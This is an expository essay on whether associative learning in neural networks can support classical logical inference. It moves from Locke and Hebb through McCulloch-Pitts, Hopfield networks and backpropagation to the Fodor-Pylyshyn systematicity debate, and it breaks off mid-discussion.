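# Can Associative Learning in Neural Networks Support Logical Inference?

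## Association and logical inference: what the question asks

Artificial neural networks are computing systems made of many simple, connected elements. They learn by changing the strengths of the connections, and at first they learn which things tend to occur together. Classical logic instead concerns which conclusions must be true if certain premises are true, whatever the premises are about. Long before anyone built a neural network, philosophers and psychologists wondered whether a mind that works by association could also reason logically. Researchers now ask the same question about language models, which are neural networks trained on text.

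John Locke introduced the phrase "association of ideas" in 1700 as a contrast with reason. He thought some ideas have a natural connection, which reason traces, while others are joined only by chance or custom. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind* notes that Locke saw these habitual pairings as the root of madness. Four decades later, David Hume took association to be the general principle by which one thought follows another. Much of the argument over neural networks is still between those two positions.

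### Units, weights and learning

A neural network consists of units, which are simplified counterparts of nerve cells. Each unit has an activation, a number that measures how active it is, and each connection between units has a weight. Activity in the sending unit excites the receiving unit if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. The receiving unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection and adds up the products. For example, if a unit for rain has an activation of 1 and is connected to a unit for wet streets with a weight of 0.8, it adds 0.8 to that unit's sum. In many designs, the receiving unit's activation stays at zero unless the sum reaches a threshold. Input units receive signals from outside the network, output units hold the result, and hidden units lie in between. All the units compute roughly the same function, so a network's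 abilities depend mainly on its weights, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains.

A neural network learns by changing its weights. Hebb's rule strengthens the connection between two units whenever both are active. Backpropagation, the usual method when a trainer has examples of the right answers, repeatedly adjusts every weight to reduce the difference between the network's output and the desired output. Both methods produce a large set of numbers, and no single number is a sentence or a rule.

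### What an association is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* (Eric Mandelbaum and Raphaël Millière, 2025 revision) defines two representations as associated when activating either one tends to activate the other directly, without another mental state, such as a stored rule, in between. Someone who associates SALT with PEPPER tends to think of pepper when thinking of salt, and vice versa. This tendency is a causal fact about the thinker and involves no claim about salt or pepper.

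Association differs from predication, which is attributing a property to a thing. A person with the association GREEN/TOUCAN tends to go from one idea to the other, but the link doesn't attribute greenness to toucans, and it can be neither true nor false. The thought "that is a toucan" attributes something to a particular bird, and it is false if the bird is a parrot. Similarly, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum point out in *Non-Inferential Transitions* that thinking SUGAR and then SWEET is not yet thinking that sugar is sweet. A premise has to be something that can be true, so a bare association cannot serve as one.

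Associations are also roughly symmetric, though one direction can be stronger than the other. People hear "salt and pepper" far more often than "pepper and salt", so SALT activates PEPPER more readily than PEPPER activates SALT. TOUCAN may bring up GREEN faster than GREEN brings up TOUCAN, because GREEN is also linked to grass, tea, moss and other things, and its activation is divided among them. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum doubt that such factors explain every case, and they consider giving each direction its own strength, such as 0.8 from ULTERIOR to MOTIVE and 0.2 back. They find this awkward for the classical theory, which was appealing because it posited a link with no internal structure.

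An artificial network can easily have a separate weight for each direction of an association. But an association that is stronger in one direction is still only a tendency for one thing to bring up another. Associations are also insensitive to logical form. The thought THAT IS NOT A BROWN COW activates whatever links BROWN and COW have, as if the NOT were absent.

### What an inference is

A classical inference draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are, because of their logical form. In modus ponens, the best-known pattern, we infer from "if it is raining, the street is wet" and "it is raining" that the street is wet. Modus tollens uses the same conditional to infer that it is not raining from the fact that the street is not wet. Inferring rain from a wet street is a mistake that logicians call affirming the consequent. A textbook from the University of British Columbia uses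 the conditional "If he is Shakespeare then he is dead", which implies that no living person is Shakespeare but not that every dead man is.

Because the definition makes logical inference depend on form, even a perfectly reliable link between two contents can fall short of logic. The pattern that leads from bad weather to a cancelled game also leads from a wax apple to an inedible one, and it would work for any other pair of sentences. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) imagine a system with a built-in routine that moves from IT IS RAINING to THE STREETS ARE WET. The routine may never misfire, and if no amount of conditioning can alter it, it isn't an association. But it isn't a logical rule either, because it applies only to rain and streets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives a similar example, the step from "x is water" to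 "x is H₂O". Many philosophers hold that this step could not possibly lead from truth to falsehood, yet it took chemistry to discover it.

Logics differ in how much of an argument's form they represent. Propositional logic treats whole sentences as its smallest parts and connects them with "and", "or", "not" and "if". First-order logic also represents the structure within sentences, using names for individual things, predicates for properties and relations, and variables with the quantifiers "for all" and "there is". For example, if every street in the town is wet, and Elm Street is a street in the town, then Elm Street is wet. This argument is valid in first-order logic because the second premise supplies a value for the variable in the first, but it is not valid in propositional logic, which treats the premises and conclusion as three unrelated sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's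 *Classical Logic* (2000) sets out a system of rules for such arguments and proves it sound, which means that no derivation in it goes from true premises to a false conclusion.

### One hundred days

A small table shows how much the two relations can differ. Suppose an observer records the weather and the state of one street on 100 days.

| | Street wet | Street dry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20 | 0 | 20 |
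| No rain | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The usual measure of association for such a table is the correlation coefficient phi, which here is (20 × 70 − 0 × 10) / √(20 × 80 × 30 × 70), or about 0.76. Swapping rain and wetness doesn't change phi, but it does change whether the conditional holds. "If rain then wet" has no exceptions in the record, while "if wet then rain" fails on 10 of the 30 wet days, perhaps because someone had washed the street.

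Some measures of association are one-way, such as DeltaP, which psychologists use to measure the difference that the presence of one event makes to the frequency of another. The street was wet on all of the rainy days and on 12.5% of the rest, so DeltaP from rain to a wet street is 0.875. Rain had fallen on two thirds of the wet days and on none of the dry ones, so DeltaP in the other direction is 0.667. *A computationally and cognitively plausible model of supervised and unsupervised learning* (2020) describes correlation as the mean of the two.

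The same paper specifies the geometric mean, √(0.875 × 0.667), which is again 0.76. People seem to judge association by the one-way figure, since *Evaluation* (2020) reports that DeltaP predicts their judgements well.

But even a one-way measure doesn't show whether a rule holds without exception. If the street had instead been wet on 18 of the 20 rainy days and on 2 of the other 80, DeltaP from rain to wetness would still be 0.875, and phi would rise from 0.76 to 0.875. Yet "if rain then wet", which had no exceptions in the original record, would have two, as would "if wet then rain".

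The original table has no exceptions, but it also doesn't establish that rain always wets the street, because no finite number of cases can guarantee that the next one will match. Even if every swan seen so far has been white, the next one may be black. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequence uses this example to distinguish inductive arguments, whose premises make a conclusion likely, from deductive ones, whose premises guarantee it.

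### Four demands

From all this one can read off what a network would have to do in order to reason classically.

A network that supports logical inference would have to distinguish "if A then B" from "if B then A". A one-way connection from rain to wetness is not enough, because modus tollens also runs backwards, from a dry street to the absence of rain. That inference is correct on all 70 dry days in the original table. The network has to allow it while blocking the inference from a wet street to rain.

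Certainty requires that a conclusion hold whenever the premises do, and that it still hold when more premises are added, a property logicians call weakening. Given "if it rains, the street is wet" and "it is raining", it follows that the street is wet, even if we add that an awning covers the street. A reasoner who then doubts the conclusion has to give up a premise. A network can handle the awning more simply, with a negative weight that lowers the activation of the wet-street unit, which may well be more sensible but isn't classical inference.

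First-order logic requires a network to handle variables. To apply the rule that if x wronged y, then y has a complaint against x, the network must keep track of which person fills which role, a task known as variable binding. If it represents "Audrey wronged Max" merely by activating AUDREY, WRONGED and MAX together, it has the same pattern for "Max wronged Audrey", and the pattern doesn't determine who has the complaint. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn based a famous objection to neural networks on this kind of difficulty in 1988.

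Finally, logical inference requires chaining, which means that the conclusion of one step must be able to serve as a premise of the next, to any depth. The rule of cut guarantees this, and it is why mathematicians can prove a lemma once and then reuse it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on classical logic proves the rule for its system. Activation usually weakens as it spreads along associative links, and small error rates add up. A process that gets each step right 99 times in 100, with independent errors, completes a chain of 100 steps correctly only about 37% of the time.

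### Right answers are not enough

Checking conclusions is not enough to test for inference, because premises and conclusions that often occur together can become associated. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe a person who eats a banana every morning and thinks about breakfast every evening. In time, I WILL EAT A BANANA TOMORROW brings up I WILL EAT SOMETHING YELLOW TOMORROW through repetition alone, so the person reaches the correct conclusion without using logic.

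They propose distinguishing inference from association by what would change each. Someone who learns that bananas are red, and that the yellow ones were a prank, should stop inferring yellow from banana. An association would persist despite this information and fade only after the person repeatedly encountered one idea without the other.

They also cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues (2012). Subjects read a conditional, "if p then q", for two and a half seconds, and then p appeared for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for them to notice. This made q easier to process. Flashing q instead did not make p easier to process, although the subjects had just read both. A symmetric association between p and q would have helped in both directions. The result isn't conclusive, since the conditional presents p before q, and order alone can make an association stronger forwards than backwards.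 But it illustrates the right kind of test, one in which association and inference predict different answers. For an artificial network, the closest equivalent is to fill a familiar logical form with contents that never appeared together in its training data.

### Four meanings of "support"

Whether association can support inference also depends on what "support" means, and the answer can be yes in one sense and no in another.

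An engineer could choose a network's weights by hand so that it carries out logic. This can almost certainly work, because a network can implement a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a general-purpose computer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on association, many defenders of symbolic theories of mind accept that the brain is an associative network and hold that it runs a symbolic program. On that view, the reasoning is not associative even though the links between units are. But building a network by hand doesn't show whether learning could find the same weights.

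A weaker claim is that some logic, not necessarily classical, describes a network's behaviour. This means that the network's states, read as sentences, stand in the relations that the logic specifies. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum warn that describing the spread of activation between two logically related thoughts as following a rule does not make it an inference. For them, the transition must depend on the structure of the representations across the whole range of contents.

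Most people who ask the question probably want to know whether a network that starts without logical rules can learn inference from examples and then apply it to new material. This is the hardest sense of the question to establish, because a network could learn either a rule or many associations between particular premises and conclusions from the same examples.

One can also connect a network to a separate logical program. The program can then meet the four demands, but it is still unsettled how much the network contributes and whether it passes the program the right premises. Some designs build symbolic operations into the network itself, so the boundary between network and program is not always sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism suggests that, once such hybrids exist, whether a brain processes symbols may turn out to be a matter of degree.

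## 1943 to 1986: logic by wiring, association by learning

The first mathematical theory of neural networks was a theory of logic, and its networks did not learn. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a young logician, presented it in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). They started from the fact that a nerve cell either fires or does not, much as a sentence in classical logic is either true or false. They therefore took the firing of a cell to stand for a sentence that is true exactly when the cell has received enough excitation. Connections between cells then correspond to logical relations between sentences.

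### Logic from threshold units

A McCulloch-Pitts unit has an activation of 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose inputs A and B each reach a unit through a weight of 1. With a threshold of 2, the unit is active only when both inputs are, so it computes "A and B". With a threshold of 1, either input is enough, so it computes "A or B". If the threshold is 1 and the weight from B is −1, the unit computes "A and not B".

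| A | B | A + B | "A and B" (threshold 2) | "A or B" (threshold 1) | A − B | "A and not B" (threshold 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The original units had a stricter kind of inhibition, in which a single active inhibitory connection kept a unit from firing, whatever other input it received. McCulloch and Pitts proved that the two kinds are equivalent apart from timing.

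A unit that computes only "not A" needs an extra input that is always active, because the unit has to be active when A is inactive, and nothing else excites it then. If that input has a weight of 1, A has a weight of −1 and the unit has a threshold of 1, the sum is 1 when A is inactive and 0 when A is active. McCulloch and Pitts showed that without such an input, a network with no loops can compute a formula only if the formula is false whenever all its parts are false. That excludes "if A then B", which in classical logic is true when A and B are both false.

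Since the output of one unit can be an input to another a moment later, a designer can build complicated formulas from these parts. McCulloch and Pitts did so for an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but only cold if it touches the skin for longer. In their network, the heat unit becomes active if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two. The cold unit becomes active if the cold receptor fired on both of the last two steps.

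Networks like this can distinguish a rule from its converse. If A is rain and B is a wet street, the unit for "A and not B" is active on exactly those days that break the rule "if it rains, the street is wet". Swapping the unit's two weights makes it detect violations of the converse, "if the street is wet, it is raining". The results are certain as long as no unit misfires, and the designer can add steps of inference by adding units. Variables are harder to represent, because the formulas describe particular cells at particular times. Networks with loops can express "at some earlier time" or "at every time so far", but nothing in them ranges over people or streets. McCulloch and Pitts remarked, without proof, that a network with a tape it can read and write can compute whatever a Turing machine can. Symbols on the tape could then serve as variables.

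All of this depends on someone designing the wiring. In the theory, the structure of the network never changes, and the proofs are in effect building instructions. McCulloch and Pitts briefly considered learning. They imagined a connection that has no effect until the cells at its two ends have fired together, and they showed that a fixed network containing a loop could behave in the same way. The formula for that network expresses an association in logic, with the third cell firing if the second has just fired, or if the first has just fired and had fired together with the second at some earlier time. But they warned that the equivalence was only formal, and they regarded real learning as an enduring change.

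### Hebb's rule

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb built a theory on that kind of change. His book *The Organization of Behavior* proposed that when one cell repeatedly takes part in firing another, some growth or metabolic change makes the first cell better at firing the second. The Canadian Association for Neuroscience's *Donald Olding Hebb* quotes this passage as the best-known part of the book. Brown (2020), in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, cites Hebb's own remark in the book that the general idea is an old one, and finds a similar mechanism in a 1903 speech by Ivan Pavlov.

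Hebb's theory had no inhibitory connections, even though Hebb had written about inhibition in the 1930s. The existence of inhibition in the brain was still disputed, and Hebb later admitted being afraid to postulate it. This is a serious gap for logic, because a network of threshold units with only positive weights can compute "and" and "or" but cannot compute "not", since switching on more inputs can never switch a unit off.

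Later researchers wrote Hebb's proposal as a formula, Δw = η·x·y. Here x and y are the activations of the sending and receiving units, Δw is the change in the weight between them, and η (eta) is a small number that sets the speed of learning. With η = 0.1, the weight increases by 0.1 each time both activations are 1 and doesn't change when either is 0. The rule is local because each change depends only on activity at the two ends of the connection, which a real synapse could plausibly detect. It also needs no teacher, because the formula doesn't compare the output with a correct answer.

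To apply the rule to the 100 days of weather from the opening example, let +1 stand for rain or a wet street and −1 for no rain or a dry street. The product x·y is +1 on the 90 days when rain and wetness agree and −1 on the 10 when they differ, so a weight that starts at zero ends at 0.1 × 80, or 8. In the altered record, where "if rain then wet" has two exceptions, rain and wetness agree on 96 days and the weight ends at 9.2. So the weight, like phi, is larger for the record in which the conditional has exceptions.

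In that example the weather fixed both activations. When the receiving unit's activation depends on the weight, each increase in the weight makes the next increase larger. Take a single input that is always 1 and a receiving unit whose activation equals the weight w. Each step adds 0.1w, so the weight grows by 10% every time and after 50 steps is about 117 times its original size. More generally, lecture slides from MIT prove that if a unit adds up its weighted inputs, the sum of its squared weights changes at a rate of 2ηy², where η is the learning rate and y is the unit's activation. This rate is never negative. Zenke and Gerstner (2017) describe this as a positive feedback loop in *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales* and conclude that models need an added constraint, such as one that shrinks a unit's other weights whenever one of them grows.

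Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, found a constraint that keeps the rule local: Δw = η·y·(x − y·w). The subtracted term grows with the output. With the single input above, the change becomes η·w·(1 − w²), and a positive weight settles at 1.

With many inputs that average zero, the weights converge on the principal component, the combination of inputs that varies most. For two inputs that vary equally and tend to rise and fall together, their weights end up equal, so the unit's output is proportional to the sum of the inputs. If the input is one fixed pattern plus random noise, the weights converge on the pattern. A stabilised Hebbian unit is therefore good at finding inputs that vary together, but it still learns only from correlations.

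### Recall by settling

Hebbian links that run in both directions between many units can complete a partial pattern or repair a damaged one. The physicist John Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, connected every unit to every other, with the same weight both ways. The arithmetic is simplest if every unit has a value of +1 or −1. Storing a pattern then means multiplying the values of each pair of units and adding the product to the weight between them, which is Hebb's rule with η set to 1. To recall the pattern, the units start in a partial or damaged version of it and update one at a time in random order. Each unit adds up its weighted input and takes the value +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative.

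A network of four units can store the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1). The first two units have the same value, as do the last two, so each of those pairs gets a weight of +1, and every other pair gets −1. If the network is then given (+1, +1, −1, +1), in which the last value is wrong, the fourth unit receives (−1)(+1) + (−1)(+1) + (+1)(−1) = −3 and switches to −1. The other three units receive +1, +1 and −1, which match their current values, so they stay the same and the network returns to the stored pattern.

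Hopfield used a number called the energy to show that settling must end. The energy is found by multiplying each pair's weight by the values of its two units, adding the results for all pairs, and reversing the sign. Every switch lowers the energy (in the example it falls from 0 to −6), and in a finite network it cannot keep falling forever. From 1991, researchers used the same quantity to represent logical rules.

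The network performs pattern completion, retrieving a whole stored pattern from part of it. Hopfield's example was a bibliographic reference, where the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" might be enough to retrieve both authors, the journal and the page. Attention in current language models performs a related kind of recall.

The same weights hold all the patterns, so each pattern acts as noise in the recall of the others. Hopfield put the limit at about 0.15 patterns per unit. In simulations with 100 units, five random patterns were almost always stable. With 15 patterns, about half were recalled with fewer than five wrong units, and the rest changed into quite different patterns. Adding still more patterns makes all of them irretrievable unless old ones fade.

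The network also has false memories, stable states that nobody stored. Reversing every value in a pattern leaves all the products unchanged, so (−1, −1, +1, +1) is as stable as the pattern in the example. When Hopfield started a network of 30 units with five stored patterns from random states, about 85% of the trials ended in a stored pattern or its reversal, and 10% ended in states with no obvious meaning. Similar patterns can also merge, as two that differed in only 10 of 100 units often did.

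Pattern completion meets none of the four requirements of logic, and the failure is clearest for direction. If a network with one unit for rain and one for a wet street stores the 100 days of weather, the weight between the units is 80. Fixing rain at +1 sets wetness to +1, as modus ponens requires, and fixing wetness at −1 sets rain to −1, as modus tollens requires. But fixing wetness at +1 also sets rain to +1, which is affirming the consequent, and fixing rain at −1 sets wetness to −1, although the street was wet on 10 of the 80 days without rain. The same positive weight produces all four inferences, and nothing in the network distinguishes the two valid ones from the two invalid ones.

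The network's conclusions aren't certain because they depend on what else it has stored and, when the starting state is ambiguous, on chance. Adding a premise by fixing one more unit can also move the network from one memory to another, which can overturn a conclusion. The network can't handle variables because, as with Audrey and Max, the set of active units doesn't show who fills which role.

The network does not chain from one stored pattern to the next, because it stays where it is once it has settled. Hopfield tried adding one-way terms that pushed it from each pattern towards the next, but he could not produce sequences longer than four states, and the network did not follow even these short sequences faithfully.

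### What pairs of units cannot show

Some regularities cannot be detected by looking at units two at a time, no matter how many examples there are. The standard case is exclusive-or, "A or B but not both".

| A | B | Output | A × output | B × output | A × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
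| Sum | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hebb's rule adds up these products, so after all four cases every weight is zero and the network has learned nothing. The inputs still fully determine the output, but the regularity involves all three values at once, since A × B × output is −1 in every row. With activations of 1 and 0, the products don't cancel, but their sum is the same as if the output were independent of each input.

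No learning rule can make a single threshold unit compute exclusive or, because no weights would work. With inputs of 1 and 0, the threshold has to be above zero so that the unit is inactive when both inputs are off. Each weight has to reach the threshold on its own so that either input alone activates the unit. But then the two weights add up to at least twice the threshold, so the unit is also active when both inputs are on, when it should be inactive. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made limits of this kind famous in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). They also speculated that nobody would be able to train networks with hidden units, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism, their book helped cut off research funding for the field for over a decade.

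McCulloch and Pitts's components are enough to wire a solution by hand. One hidden unit computes "A and not B", another computes "B and not A", and the output unit is active if either hidden unit is. The output does correlate with each hidden unit, so ordinary pairwise links from the hidden units to the output can complete the solution.

The hidden units still had to learn those roles. A trainer can supply the right values for the output, but Smolensky (1988) observed in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* that no one tells the hidden units what their values should be.

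For networks without hidden units, researchers already had the delta rule, Δw = η·(desired − actual)·x, which replaces the receiving unit's activation in Hebb's formula with that unit's error. It eventually finds weights that give the right output for every example, if such weights exist. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams extended the rule to hidden units with backpropagation. Their units have a smooth response instead of a sharp threshold, so a slight change in a weight slightly changes the output. The procedure runs an example forward through the network, compares the output with the desired one, and works backwards to calculate how much each hidden unit contributed to the error.

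Suppose an output unit has an activation of 0.5 when it should have 1, an error of 0.5. With the usual S-shaped response, the slope at that point is 0.25, so the unit's error signal is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. A hidden unit with an activation of 0.5 and a weight of 2 to that output gets an error signal of 0.125 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.0625. If the hidden unit receives an input of 1, the weight on that input changes by η × 1 × 0.0625, where η is the learning rate. Repeating these changes over many examples can teach hidden units to detect the input combinations needed for exclusive-or.

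Unlike Hebb's rule, backpropagation needs a teacher, and each change it makes to a weight depends on errors elsewhere in the network. But it still learns from co-occurrence. Each change is a product of the sending unit's activation and the receiving unit's error signal, and the sum of these products over the examples measures how the two vary together. The network learns only from inputs and desired outputs that the trainer presents together, and no one gives it a rule. A chapter in the first volume of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the collection with which Rumelhart, McClelland and colleagues (1986) revived the field, describes the delta rule as learning "statistical associations".

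Success on exclusive-or does not show that a network has learned a rule, because training covers all four cases and the network could succeed by memorising them.

### Logic with paper and pencil

A network that settles into an interpretation, or maps an input to an output, is not working through a proof. In *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, in the second volume of the same collection, Rumelhart, Smolensky, McClelland and colleagues (1986) asked how people can do logic if their basic mental operations are not logical. They suggested that people turn logical problems into the kinds of problems they are good at. In their account, people recognise patterns quickly, anticipate the results of actions, and can change their surroundings to represent something.

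Rumelhart and colleagues give the example of 343 × 822. Hardly anyone can see the answer immediately, but a person who has written one number under the other can see that the first step is to put a 6 below the 3 and the 2. This changes what is on the paper, which lets the person see the next step. The person can therefore do a long calculation by recognizing one easy step at a time. Rumelhart and colleagues called this "real symbol processing", and they were beginning to think that it was the main kind people can do.

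Writing the steps on paper makes up for much of what settling lacks. It preserves each intermediate result for the next step, so results don't fade along the chain. A digit's column shows whether it counts ones, tens or hundreds, which is a simple form of variable binding. The person can still misread a step, but the written steps can be checked.

An obvious objection is that people can solve simple syllogisms without drawing anything. Given "all A are B" and "no C are B", most people can work out in their heads that no A are C. Rumelhart and colleagues replied that such a person imagines a diagram with a circle for A inside a larger circle for B, and a separate circle for C. They thought this ability comes from experience with real diagrams, just as mental multiplication comes from multiplying on paper. The reply is coherent, but they offered no experiment showing that people learn to use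 real diagrams before imagined ones.

Two networks of 67 units each play noughts and crosses. One settles on a move and the other on the opponent's reply, and each takes the other's result as input until the game ends. This produces a sequence of steps without a separate mechanism for sequencing. But the networks had not learned to play. Their builders had designed the hidden units by hand, including one kind that detects two friendly pieces in a line.

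The essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* (2026) defends the 1986 proposal with evidence about human error. Its author taught people some elementary group theory, a branch of algebra, through examples and found that almost none could then consistently draw correct formal conclusions. Professional mathematicians also publish mistakes, and the essay argues that this is surprising if human reasoning rests on a symbolic system that guarantees correct steps. These errors fit the proposal, but they would also fit a symbolic system with limited memory.

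Neither kind of evidence explains where notations come from. Rumelhart and colleagues thought that people usually inherit them from their culture, where they developed slowly from simpler ones, and learn them in school. They conceded that inventing a new notation might take a kind of abstract thinking that their account did not cover, and they called their ideas as a whole "highly speculative".

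## 1988 to 1997: the objection that associations lack structure, and the networks built to answer it

Rumelhart and colleagues thought that people do most of their symbol processing on paper. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued instead that thinking itself operates on structured symbols, and that networks of associated units cannot explain it. They were criticizing connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with networks of simple units, which they saw as a revival of the old psychology of association. Over the next ten years, their critics disputed the argument and built networks that could represent relations such as who loves whom.

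### Two ways from "A and B" to "A"

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that make the same inference. One is a network in which a unit for "A and B" has connections to a unit for A and a unit for B, and activates both when it becomes active. The other writes expressions on a tape, and whenever one of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P.

On the tape, the expression "A and B" physically contains the expression "A", and the machine copies that part. The same rule works however complicated the sentences are, so the machine can derive "A or B or C" from "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)". In the network, "A and B" is only a label on a unit, for people who read the diagram. The unit has no parts that mean A or B, and swapping all the labels would not change how activity flows. The network needs more units and another connection to get from "C and D" to C.

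Fodor and Pylyshyn define a classical system by two properties of the tape machine. Its representations have parts, and the meaning of a whole depends on what the parts mean and how they fit together. Its operations depend on this structure, so one operation applies to every expression of a given form.

The links in the network also have a different origin. If the network learned to go from "A and B" to A, it did so because the two units were often active together, or because both were correlated with some feedback signal. The strength of the link depends on these frequencies, not on the structure of the two thoughts. Hebb's rule would strengthen a link from A back to "A and B" on the same occasions, although inferring "A and B" from A is invalid.

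### The trouble with sets of active units

An obvious repair is to give each part of a thought its own unit and represent the thought by the set of active units. But "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" would then activate the same units, so the set doesn't show who loves whom. Some connectionists had therefore proposed units that combine a person with a role, so that "John loves Mary" activates JOHN-SUBJECT, LOVES and MARY-OBJECT, a different set from the one for "Mary loves John".

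The problem returns when someone has two thoughts at once. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates six units, and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" activates the same six. More specific units, such as one for John as a lover of Mary, would separate these cases, but the network would then need roughly as many units as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about as many well-formed twenty-word English sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. Even with all those units, the network could not distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary".

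JOHN-SUBJECT and JOHN-OBJECT are also unrelated units whose labels merely look alike. A network could easily have one without the other.

### Thoughts that come in families

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought human minds are never like that. Their older argument concerns productivity, the ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. A finite mind can do this only if it builds its representations out of reusable parts. Rumelhart and McClelland had denied that people have such an ability, since hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that this sentence overloads memory, while people easily follow the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, in which a dog chases a cat, the cat has eaten a rat, and each new clause describes the last thing mentioned. A Turing machine with too little memory needs only a longer tape, but adding units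 to a network changes its connections and so makes it a different machine. (Rumelhart's paper and pencil would supply the longer tape, though outside the head.)

Nobody ever produces an unlimited number of sentences, so Fodor and Pylyshyn put less weight on the ability to do so in principle than on systematicity, the fact that whoever can think one thought can think others built from the same parts. They contrast this with learning a language from a phrase book, where a tourist could learn to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without being able to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in this position. Likewise, nobody can think that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John.

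They make the same claim about inference. Someone who infers that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store", and from a similar sentence that lists four people, will also infer it from one that lists three. In a network where each premise has its own unit, each of these inferences needs its own connection. The network could therefore model a mind that draws the inference from lists of one, three or five people but not two, four or six, or only from premises it learned on a particular day of the week.

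Chaining premises raises a related problem. From "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris", it follows that turtles are slower than Ferraris only if "slower than" means the same in both premises. Smolensky had suggested that a concept's representation changes with its context and that the versions share a family resemblance. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that nobody had defined a kind of resemblance that would guarantee the conclusion.

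Put together, the argument has five steps:

1. Human thought and inference are systematic, and this is no accident.
2. Representations with shared parts, and operations that respond to structure, would explain it.
3. Associative links record only which units are active together, so they leave it unexplained.
4. There is no other explanation on offer.
5. Therefore the mind is a classical system at the level of thoughts, whatever it is made of.

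Connectionists then face a dilemma. If their networks lack structured representations, they cannot explain systematicity. If the networks have structured representations and operations that use that structure, they merely implement a classical system, much as a computer's circuits implement a program. Fodor and Pylyshyn also considered a compromise that combines structured representations with purely associative processes, which they compared to "having the can but not the opener".

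The second half of the dilemma is a problem only for someone who wants a new theory of the mind. If the question is whether learned links can support logical inference, a network that learned to implement a classical system would show that they can.

### Is thought that systematic, and is this the best explanation?

The evidence for the first step is uneven. Fodor and Pylyshyn said they were "prepared to bet" that animals are systematic too, so that an animal that can learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger, but they reported no experiment. They also accepted that idioms are exceptions, since knowing "kick" and "bucket" doesn't help anyone understand "kick the bucket".

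The claim that thought is systematic is weakest for inference. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that no existing logic captures more than a tiny fraction of the inferences people make in experiments. But people who make logical mistakes can still think both that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John. Critics of systematicity have more trouble disputing this ability, and McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* (2009) defends the claim against them.

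Some philosophers hold that systematicity needs no explanation because it is part of what we mean by a thought: we wouldn't credit anyone with the thought that John loves Mary unless they could also think that Mary loves John. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, replied that even if isolated states don't count as thoughts, we still need to explain how people come to have so many states that do. Lormand also doubted that evolution could explain systematicity. Natural selection might give an insect four related thoughts about warm or cold food and water, but people have far too many thoughts, and these vary too much from person to person, for each to be innate.

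Other critics accept that thought is systematic but reject Fodor and Pylyshyn's inference that the mind is classical because this would best explain systematicity. The inference is not deductively valid, since the best available explanation can be false, and critics doubt that a classical architecture explains systematicity at all. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's example grammar, a sentence consists of a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, the grammar allows "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". But a classical machine could instead have one class of words for subjects, containing only "John", and another for objects, containing only "the girl". It would still have parts and rules that respond to structure, but it could form only the sentence "John loves the girl".

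Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence from the psychologist Steven Pinker that children never treat subjects and objects as different kinds of phrase. The definition of a classical system does not require this, so classical theories need an extra assumption, just as network theories do. The classical assumption is arguably more natural, because a grammar with one class of noun phrases is simpler than a grammar with two, whereas a network with a separate unit for every thought needs a separate assumption for each pair of related thoughts.

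### Is implementation "mere"?

Chater and Oaksford rejected the description of networks on which the argument rests. They argued that researchers had been trying to put structured representations into networks since at least 1981, so structure could not be what divided the two sides. In their view, the two sides really disagreed about whether one can specify how the mind works without considering what it runs on. If one can, describing the implementation adds little to psychology.

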